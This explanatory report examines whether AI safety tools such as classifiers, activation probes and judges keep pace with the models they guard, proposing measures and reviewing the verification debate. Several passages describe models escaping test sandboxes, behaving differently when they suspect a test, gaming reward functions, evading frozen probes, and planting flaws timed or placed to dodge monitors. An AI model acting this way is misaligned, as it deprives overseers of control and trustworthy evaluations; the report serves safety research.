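# Whether Safety Tools Scale as Fast as the AI Systems They Are Meant to Secure

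## Safety tools and the systems they guard

AI safety tools are the methods and programs that developers use to inspect, score, filter or test an AI system. Some involve no AI, such as a panel of biologists who grade a model's answers. Many are themselves AI models, such as a classifier that blocks requests for exploit code or a language model that grades another model's work. The system they guard is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate text.

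Developers replace the AI systems that safety tools guard every few months, and a tool that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. A safety tool keeps pace if it maintains a stated level of safety performance, at an acceptable cost, as the system it guards improves. Researchers and developers disagree about whether safety tools in general can do this.

### A release in November 2026

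On November 9, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 is for organizations that apply for fuller access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published safety assessment of the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is dated September 1. In the roughly ten weeks between the two releases, the company had to decide which of its existing safety tools still worked.

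Anthropic's safety classifiers block tasks such as penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing (about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the count alone doesn't show whether the missing blocks had all been on harmless requests or some had been on dangerous ones. Anthropic had deliberately accepted some overblocking on at least one sibling model, Claude Opus 5.5. That model's *System Card* (2026), dated September 22, describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) while the company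 worked to reduce false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged).

The behavioral tests are harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, that could explain part of the drop, and the published rates don't show how much. Anthropic therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability research.

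Claims such as "as robust as before" depend on the tests used to support them. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying in November that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

Three weeks after the release, Anthropic delayed its next model. *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, says chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on November 30 that the company needed more time to strengthen its protections. The report also says Anthropic's own models found more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in the company's internal infrastructure, a protective use of the skill that the cybersecurity classifiers are meant to restrict.

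### What each tool does

Interpretability methods look inside the guarded model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in that list rarely stand for single concepts, because the network packs more concepts into the list than the list has places, a phenomenon that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the packing. Researchers record activations from a large body of text and train the autoencoder to rewrite each one as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

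activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that entry, called a latent, is active. Training penalizes error in the rebuilt activation and also penalizes activity among the f values, which drives nearly all of them to zero. To find out what a latent responds to, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a label, such as "legal disclaimers" or "errors in code". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the eventual aim of such work to a code review, in which auditors read the model's workings to find unsafe parts.

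A reward model is separate from the model whose answers it scores. To build one, developers have people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. They then train a model, usually a language model with its text output replaced by a single number, to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the common formulation, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers then train another model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well. The reward model is therefore an unusual safety tool, because it is used to train the system it guards as well as to measure it.

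A misuse classifier sits between the user and the guarded model. It takes a request, an answer or both and outputs a score for how likely the exchange is to be dangerous. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the exchange or hands it to another model. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work.

An activation probe does much the same job using the guarded model's activations as input. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of those numbers followed by a threshold. The guarded model already computes the activations in order to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. It requires labelled examples of dangerous and harmless exchanges, and access to the model's internals. A new model generally needs a new probe because its activations don't correspond to the old model's.

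AI critics and judges are language models that examine another model's work. A critic receives a task and an answer and describes the faults it finds, which gives a human evaluator better information for a decision. A judge returns a verdict directly, as a grade, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. Developers use judges heavily in testing, where thousands of answers may need marking in an afternoon.

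Detectors of AI-generated content protect schools, publishers and the public more than they protect any one model. They score how likely it is that a machine made a given text, image, recording or video. Some detectors learn from labelled human and machine samples. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each word of a text is, on the theory that machine-written text is more predictable. A third technique, watermarking, requires the generator's developer to plant a hidden statistical pattern for the detector to find. Without the developer's cooperation, the detector's operator often doesn't know which model produced the item.

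Expert human evaluation is the oldest of these tools. Specialists grade a model's answers, attempt a realistic task with its help, or try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine automated tests with expert review or manual red-teaming. They do so partly because a model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after a user reframes it several times.

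The biology tests of Mythos 5.2 are an example of such an evaluation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card on trials in which experts used the model on tasks with a 16-hour limit. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said the task would be impossible within the limit without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. thezvi accepts the conclusion that the model is below the higher risk threshold, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

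### Which tools share in the progress of AI

| Tool | What goes in | Is it a language model? | What the developer must keep supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The guarded model's activations | No | Training compute; time to label and check latents |
| Reward model | A request and an answer | Usually | Human comparisons |
| Misuse classifier | A request, an answer or both | Often a small one | Labelled examples; computing power for every request |
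| Activation probe | The guarded model's activations | No | Labelled examples for each new model |
| AI critic or judge | A task and the work to check | Yes | Computing power; human checks on accuracy |
| Detector of AI-made content | Text, image, sound or video | Many text detectors are | Samples from new generators |
| Expert human evaluation | Answers, or hours of live use | No | Specialists' time |

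A safety tool that is itself a language model can inherit capability gains, because a developer can rebuild it on a newer model. Each rebuild requires retraining the classifier or judge and checking it against people again. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends validating AI graders against human experts. A classifier that screens every request must also cost far less to run than the model it guards, so developers may keep it small even when a stronger one is available.

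Monitoring also depends on whether the monitor can be trusted. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models can currently be used to monitor other models because there has so far been no very significant scheming or collusion among them. If that changed, a more capable model could be a worse monitor.

How well probes and sparse autoencoders work also depends on the design of the model they guard. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems but rely on properties that may not last: models reason in readable text, have limited ability to game tests, and represent information internally in ways that humans can interpret. If one of these properties disappears, a tool that relies on it could fail even if its budget is unchanged.

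Human evaluation inherits least. Experts can use AI assistance, and increasingly do, but a day of a virologist's time remains a day.

### Compute, scaling laws and capability scores

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, counted in arithmetic operations. It matters here because AI performance has followed it rather closely. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that relation, usually a power law such as

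error = a × C^(−b)

where C is compute, a is a constant and b is the exponent. Small differences in the exponent add up. With b = 0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 29%; with b = 0.10 it cuts the error in half. (These exponents are only for illustration.) If researchers can fit one such law to a safety tool and another to the system it guards, they can compare the exponents and ask which side improves faster.

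In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that the compute going into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year when researchers first plotted it in the mid-2010s. The company estimated that compute rose roughly 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, and guessed that it rose another 50-fold from GPT-3 to the best models of 2023. Based on trends in cost and spending, it expected about a thousandfold increase over the following five years, which works out to roughly fourfold a year. The forecast did not include better algorithms, which raise performance further for the same compute.

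Compute measures what goes into a model, so researchers use benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, to measure what it can do. Benchmarks become less informative once models solve nearly every problem. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with thirty attempts allowed per problem. Anthropic then declared the current cyber benchmarks saturated and no longer usable for tracking progress, even though the model scored 66% on another of them, CyberGym, with a single attempt. By November the company was reporting results on a collection of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. That test also leaves little room for higher scores, since Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%.

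A general capability score combines many benchmarks into one number per model, so that new tests can replace old ones as models approach the maximum score. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI. Another common measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* treats METR's graph as the clearest sign that capabilities were still growing exponentially in early 2026. The January 2026 table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* implies that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

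AI may now be speeding up its own progress. thezvi cites a METR estimate from late 2026 that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, possibly as much as 3 times. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in pace that it could attribute to AI. The two assessments cover different models, since METR's figure is for an internal model newer than the released ones.

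### Two views of the race

According to the shared-progress view, gains in compute and capability improve safety tools as much as the systems they guard. Its best-known statements come from AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, that treating them as separate is "a false dichotomy", and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Anthropic argued the same year that some safety methods can only work on large models, and that human values should be easier for larger models to learn. A later article, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". None of the three quite promises equal progress. Altman added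 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to rise, and Anthropic left open the possibility that safety is unsolvable.

The verification-lag view holds that the ability to check AI output grows more slowly than the ability to produce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends an uncompromising version of it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people cannot inspect the output of an AI much smarter than themselves and determine whether its consequences will be good, and that an AI whose plans people can fully follow must be weaker than they are in that domain. He expects interpretability tools to help little, because training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

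*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* takes a position between the two. It agrees that, by several measures, models have become better aligned with their developers' intentions as they have become more capable. But it argues that this is not enough, because more capable models are also used for higher-stakes work, where a given failure rate does more damage. On this view, a safety tool could improve every year and still fall behind what its users need.

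## How to measure whether a safety tool keeps pace

Measuring whether a safety tool keeps pace takes more than one number, because a tool can become cheaper relative to the system it guards while catching fewer attacks, or stay accurate but be too expensive for anyone to use. Five measures cover most of what researchers mean by "keeping pace": share of cost, detection at a fixed false positive rate, skill relative to general capability, recovery time on a new model, and resistance to training against the tool.

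The example for all five is an invented misuse classifier called Gate, an activation probe whose threshold flags 1% of harmless requests. On the first model it guards, Gate catches 90% of dangerous requests.

### Share of cost

Suppose that the cost of holding a tool at a stated level of safety follows a power law in the guarded system's compute, C:

tool cost = k × C^b

Dividing by C gives the tool's share of compute:

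share = k × C^(b − 1)

The tool's share of compute grows if b is above 1 and shrinks if b is below 1. If the system's compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 3,125-fold in five years. With b = 1.2, the share rises by a factor of 3,125^0.2, which is 5, so a tool that took 2% of compute would take 10%. With b = 0.8, the share would fall to a fifth, or 0.4%.

Dividing the logarithm of the growth in tool cost by the logarithm of the growth in system compute gives a rough estimate of b from two observations. Over two years, the compute of the system that Gate guards grows 25-fold and Gate's cost grows 13-fold. That makes b about 0.8 and roughly halves Gate's share of compute, so Gate passes.

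*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes nearly the same measure and applies it to each risk separately. Canale reanalyzed public data on adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then retrain it on the attacks. The models were spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. However, the smallest models went through 60 training rounds and the largest through 5, which plausibly inflated the compute measured for small models and made the exponent look lower, and therefore better, than it is.

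A fitted exponent can also be misleading when a tool has several parts whose compute grows at different rates. Suppose one part takes 1% of compute and has b = 0.8, while another takes 0.05% and has b = 1.2. The total share falls from 1.05% to 0.45% in five years. A line fitted to those years would predict a further fall, but the share rises to 1.29% after ten years. Canale proves more generally that when a tool's compute is a sum of power laws, fits on small models underestimate the compute it needs on large ones.

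A cost measure may omit some of the work involved. In a second study by Canale, on language models of up to 72 billion parameters, evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The study's cost measure excluded both evaluation and the work of finding the failures.

A tool's absolute cost can grow large even as its share falls. At b = 0.8, five years of fivefold annual growth raise that cost 625-fold. A company might manage this if the tool mainly needs compute, but not if it needs virologists, because the company can't hire 625 times as many.

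### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

A classifier that blocks everything catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without a false positive rate beside it.

To apply this measure, a developer picks a false positive budget, say 1%, and sets the threshold that meets it on the current model. After the guarded model changes, the developer leaves the threshold alone and counts again, using the formula in *Beyond AUROC* (2026):

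realized false positive rate = harmless requests flagged / harmless requests tested

The developer also counts the share of dangerous requests caught, then resets the threshold to 1% and repeats both counts. This measures how the tool performs both without maintenance (the frozen threshold) and with it (the reset threshold).

Researchers often report AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random dangerous item above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even though more harmless requests now score above the detector's fixed threshold.

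In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze a probe and its threshold, set for a 1% false positive rate, and replaced the model underneath. They did this in 18 test cases built on 16 public model updates. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, yet in 11 cases the false positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case the probe became too lenient, and its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts needed no new labels, and in the nine cases of the study's first phase it brought the false positive rate back to within 4% of its target.

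Gate behaves the same way. On the next model, its frozen threshold flags 4% of harmless requests. Resetting the threshold lowers that to 1%, and Gate then catches 89% of dangerous requests, so it passes if someone resets the threshold.

Even a carefully reset threshold is reliable only for the kind of harmless request used to set it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. A threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's when the legitimate tasks changed. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut correct detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

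### Skill against general capability

To compare a tool's skill with the skill it has to counter, researchers first need a general capability score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which argues that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, gives a simple way to calculate one. Researchers put the results of many models on many benchmarks into a table, rescale each benchmark to the same mean and spread, and extract the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most across models. Each model's value on that sum is its capability score.

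The measure is then a ratio of two slopes:

pace ratio = tool skill gained per point of capability / opposing skill gained per point of capability

A safety tool gains on its opponent when the ratio of its rate of improvement to its opponent's is above 1. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports a ratio of this kind for models that plan a robot's actions. As model size increased across 18 open models, the safety of the plans improved 0.45 times as fast as their feasibility (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55). The study compares a model's safety with its own ability and involves no separate tool, but the same calculation works for a tool and its opponent.

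When tool and opponent can compete directly, both can have an Elo rating, the system used in chess. The ratings predict how often the tool wins:

chance that the tool wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − tool's rating) / 400))

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated language models this way, once as guards and once as opponents, and found that the slopes differed widely between games. Suppose Gate starts 200 Elo points ahead of a model that disguises dangerous requests, which means it wins about 76% of contests. For each point of general capability (also an Elo rating here), Gate gains 0.5 points and its opponent gains 0.75, a pace ratio of 0.67. Once general capability has risen by 400 points, Gate wins 64% of contests. After 800 points it wins only half, so it has failed to keep pace even though its own rating has risen by 400 points.

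A straight line poorly describes how skill at a game changes with general capability if that skill has a floor or a ceiling. Engels and colleagues account for both. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game at all, and above a higher level, extra capability no longer helps, just as it wouldn't help a perfect tic-tac-toe player. A slope fitted on either plateau is near zero and can't be used to predict how skill changes between them.

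A safety tool can seem to stop improving because of the scale used to measure it. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to tell true statements from false ones. As model size increased, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.944 and seemed to level off near its maximum of 1. But the remaining error, 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 to 0.056 along a power law, by about 14% with each doubling of model size, with no sign of leveling off.

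### Recovery time on a new model

While developers rebuild or repair a probe for a new model, either users have a less protected model or the release has to wait. The natural measure sets the delay against the pace of releases:

exposed share = days until the tool regains its old performance / days between model releases

Gate's developers need three weeks to collect labels, retrain and check the result. When a new model came out every 30 weeks, Gate was below standard for 10% of the time. With a release every 10 weeks, it is below standard for 30% of the time, even though the team works as fast as ever. The developers can reduce this share only if they can start on the new model before its release.

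Published studies contain more evidence on how much performance returns than on how many days it takes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two open models, altered the models, and counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, a round of further training, caused them in 43% to 54%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes performed worse after safety fine-tuning, with no comparable drop from quantization alone. Duan's figures may well understate the problem, since a new release involves far more retraining than his small updates.

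Repair looked easy in Duan's tests. Retraining restored a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another method, which used fewer resources, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. It ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones.

But Duan called a probe repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim tested two such maps and also measured the false positive rate at the old threshold. AUROC held up, but with one of the maps, the false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. A developer who watches only AUROC would therefore record the repair as finished too early.

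The part of the delay spent on labeling could shrink as models grow. In Wu and Wei's experiment, a probe on the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while a probe on the largest needed 240.

### Resistance to training against the tool

If developers train a system against a safety tool's score, as they do with reward models, the system may learn to behave better or to get past the tool. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples need not predict which. A direct test has four steps:

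1. Record the tool's detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.
2. Train the system to lower the tool's score.
3. Measure detection again with the tool frozen, on fresh outputs whose harmfulness an independent judge has graded.
4. Refit the tool on the trained system and measure once more.

The result is a retention figure, one for the frozen tool and one for the refitted tool:

retention = detection rate after training / detection rate before training

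*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares these conditions. When the probe stayed frozen, the model's activations shifted across the probe's fixed boundary, and it no longer flagged harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe throughout training, or refitted it from scratch after each step, the harmful signal stayed readable. Gate shows the same pattern. Its detection rate falls from 90% to 30% when it is frozen (retention 0.33) and recovers to 85% when it is refitted (0.94). Whether Gate passes depends on whether its developers can keep refitting it.

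Retention can be low even when the system has become safer. Suppose the system produced 1,000 harmful answers before training, and Gate missed 100 of them. After training it produces 100, and the frozen Gate misses 70. Retention is poor, but 70 harmful answers get through instead of 100. Without the independent judge, the developer couldn't tell this outcome from one in which the system still produces 1,000 harmful answers and has learned to get most of them past Gate.

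### Constant accuracy on growing traffic

All of these measures can come out flat while the damage grows. The expected harm from missed requests is

harm = dangerous requests × miss rate × harm per miss

A classifier that misses 1% of 100,000 dangerous requests lets 1,000 through. With ten times the traffic and the same mix of requests, it lets 10,000 through. If the guarded system also becomes so capable that each miss does twice the damage, total harm rises 20-fold, and the miss rate would have to fall to 0.05% to cancel the increase. Ten times the harmless traffic also means ten times as many wrongly flagged requests for somebody to review, if the false positive rate stays the same.

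If the system's benefits have also grown tenfold, the rate per request is a reasonable measure for harms that are small and independent of one another. Road safety statistics similarly count deaths per mile driven. The rate is much less convincing when a single miss could be catastrophic, or when an attacker who gets through once can share the method with others.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines a metric called the oversight gap for companies that use AI to do AI research. The gap is the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it actually gets. Better tools raise a company's capacity for oversight, but the gap can still widen if the need for oversight grows faster, or if the company leaves the tools unused because of cost or negligence.

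### Choices that decide the answer

Gate passes on cost and, after a re-set, on detection, but it fails on relative skill and recovery time. Averaging these results would be a mistake, because a low price doesn't make up for attackers beating the tool more and more often. Each pass or fail also depends on choices that a developer could have made differently.

Whether a tool keeps pace depends partly on which measure of growth it is compared with. Developers often scale training data in proportion to a model's parameters, so training compute grows as the square of the parameter count. A tool whose compute use grows as the 1.5 power of the parameter count falls behind if its budget grows in proportion to parameters. If the budget grows in proportion to training compute, the same tool has b = 0.75 and uses a shrinking share of the budget. The result also depends on each model's starting error.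 Canale measured the compute needed to cut a model's rate of false answers to 10% and found an exponent of 0.09 under one way of reading the data. However, larger models start closer to that target. When the target was instead half of each model's starting error, the exponent rose to 0.57.

A test of a safety tool can hold the attack's strength fixed or let it increase. Canale's spam result assumes a fixed strength. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the source of the underlying data, let both sides use more compute. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than a doubling. Against a fixed attack, the defense needs relatively less compute as models grow. When both sides add compute, the attacker has the advantage, though that advantage shrinks as models grow. A fixed test allows comparison between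 years, but it overstates how well the defense works because real attackers adapt.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can change over time but keeps the same unit, the average compute an attacker must use before attacks succeed half the time. Its results show why average-case and worst-case measurements can differ. Increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the compute required 20-fold for one kind of attack but only 2.8-fold for another that took less compute. Attackers can choose the second kind, so the 2.8-fold increase is closer to the protection that users get. Within a single model, the compute required also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Worst-case figures depend on how hard somebody searched for successful attacks, so they should be reported with the search budget.

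To settle such disputes, Canale suggests that researchers publish their targets and methods before the experiment and call a tool's resource use manageable only if the whole uncertainty interval for the exponent lies below 0.9. That conclusion would also have to hold under two ways of measuring resource use, and against both a fixed evaluator and one that grows with the model. Neither of Canale's studies meets that standard.

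## Theoretical arguments on whether checking is easier than producing

The shared-progress view needs more than the fact that many safety tools are themselves AI models. As an argument that tools will keep pace, it has four premises:

1. A stronger model makes a stronger checker.
2. Skill at checking grows at least as fast as skill at producing output with hidden faults.
3. Developers have ground truth, meaning verdicts they know to be correct, on which to train and validate the checker.
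4. Developers spend the compute and deploy the checker in time.

The conclusion needs all four. Gate, the invented classifier, became a stronger checker and still lost its lead, because its opponent improved faster.

Few people dispute that a stronger model can be a better checker, but developers first have to get it to use that ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. The paper calls a capable model misaligned if it does badly when simply asked to do the task. By this definition, a model could be capable of spotting a security hole and still not report it.

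### Answers that are quick to check

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

Sudoku is a smaller example of a problem where checking a solution is easier than finding one. The grid has 81 cells, and a solution must place each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. A checker goes through these 27 groups of nine cells, which takes 243 look-ups, and compares the grid with the printed clues. A solver who starts with 30 clues has 51 empty cells and about 5 × 10^48 ways to fill them. Good methods rule out nearly all of these early, but no known method stays quick as grids get larger. Checking does stay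 quick, and a 16-by-16 grid takes 768 look-ups.

The same look-ups also find an error whether a child or a superhuman AI filled in the grid, because a wrong solution breaks a rule or contradicts a clue.

Complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem takes grows with its size, formalizes the difference between finding an answer and checking one. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question "does this Sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is the completed grid. Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Most computer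 scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

A question in NP need not have a short certificate for a "no" answer, so there may be no short way to show that a puzzle has no solution. The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short certificate.

The AI researcher Jason Wei applies the idea to machine learning in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He places tasks on a range from those that are much easier to check than to do to those that are harder to check. Building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, although anyone can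 propose one in a sentence. Preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, a programmer can write a thorough set of tests once and then run every proposed solution against them.

Under Wei's "verifier's law," the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good answer is, checks take seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and answers can be ranked by how good they are. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular, which weakens this evidence.

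The law describes what AI can learn to produce, but it also implies a problem for safety tools. If models improve fastest at whatever a checker can score, they will also improve quickly at passing the checker. Takase's *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) quotes a June 2026 paper on training coding agents by the Qwen team, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". As an agent becomes more capable, it also gets better at finding the gap between what the reward measures and what the developers wanted.

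### A codebase with one planted flaw

An AI model might write a program with a million lines and 10,000 functions, which are blocks of code that each do one job. The model may also plant one flaw in the program that lets an outsider in.

If the flaw is inside a single function, the checker has 10,000 functions to search. But two functions can be harmless separately and dangerous together, for instance when each relies on the other to check a password, and there are about 50 million pairs. If the flaw requires three functions, there are about 167 billion combinations, and the producer needs only one. Doubling the program's size quadruples the number of pairs, but planting a flaw takes no more work than before. False alarms also increase with the number of pairs. A checker that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless pairs raises about 500 false alarms while looking for one real flaw.

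Real checkers trace how data moves through the program, run tests, and start where flaws are common, rather than trying every pair. A producer that knows this can put the flaw where the checker looks last.

A stronger model may still be better at checking the codebase, since it can read faster and hold more of the program in view. But we can't assume that checking improves at least as fast as hiding faults. A more skilled producer can't make a wrong Sudoku grid any harder to recognize, but it can use subtler combinations in a codebase, and whether the checker gains as much has to be tested by experiment. Ground truth also becomes scarce, because a developer can train the checker on flaws that somebody found or planted but not on those that everyone missed.

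Determining whether a program contains a flaw resembles an NP problem in complexity theory, because a "yes" can be proved by presenting the flaw and an input that exploits it. Determining whether the program is free of flaws resembles a co-NP problem, where a "yes" generally has no short proof. Wei's layperson can see that the website works, but this does not show whether it contains flaws.

Jan Leike proposes using a second AI to look for flaws in an AI's work. His example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk for the research organization FAR AI, is a codebase written by a language model, with many subtle bugs that people would struggle to find. A second model points out possible bugs, and a person only has to decide whether each one is real, which is much easier than finding it. Leike calls the general principle "evaluation is easier than generation". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he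 applied it to alignment research, and it was one reason he expected AI to be able to automate much of that work.

Leike's critic gives the person a certificate whenever it finds a flaw. When it finds nothing, the person has no certificate and must rely on the critic's search. A program may therefore still have bugs after the person has fixed every one the critic reported.

### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

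The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the idea that checking is easier than producing owes its appeal to a biased sample of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the ease of checking them is little evidence about other problems. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

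A reply to the post gives a simpler example, the semiprime, which is a product of two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, but confirming that a large number is a semiprime can require factoring it. This is Cook's example without the certificate. If the producer must supply the two primes, the check is quick again.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, emphasizes that option in his replies. A checker who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. He grants that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but says that a claim to have found a specific vulnerability is usually easy to check, if necessary by attacking the program. He asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognize after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest,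 whose contestants hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

Wentworth answered that people who can't recognize such flaws wouldn't notice the counterexamples, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano responded that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to recognize, then ten, then a hundred, and can settle disputed cases by running the code. This seems right for software, where an attack either works or doesn't, but it leaves open how often a critic would find the flaw.

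Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how much a checker has to catch. Wentworth says reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough to make delegating work to AI worthwhile. If a checker has a 30% chance of catching each planted flaw, a producer that plants one in each of ten deliveries has about a 3% chance of never being caught, but one that waits and plants a single flaw in the most important delivery has a 70% chance. Christiano's standard therefore suits repeated work with recoverable failures much better than a single decision with irreversible results.

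Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends his case to ordinary purchases. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually expect to find faults well worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to remove such faults. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem, and puts the chance that Christiano is basically right about verification at approximately zero. He still gives a significant probability to AI doing most alignment work successfully.

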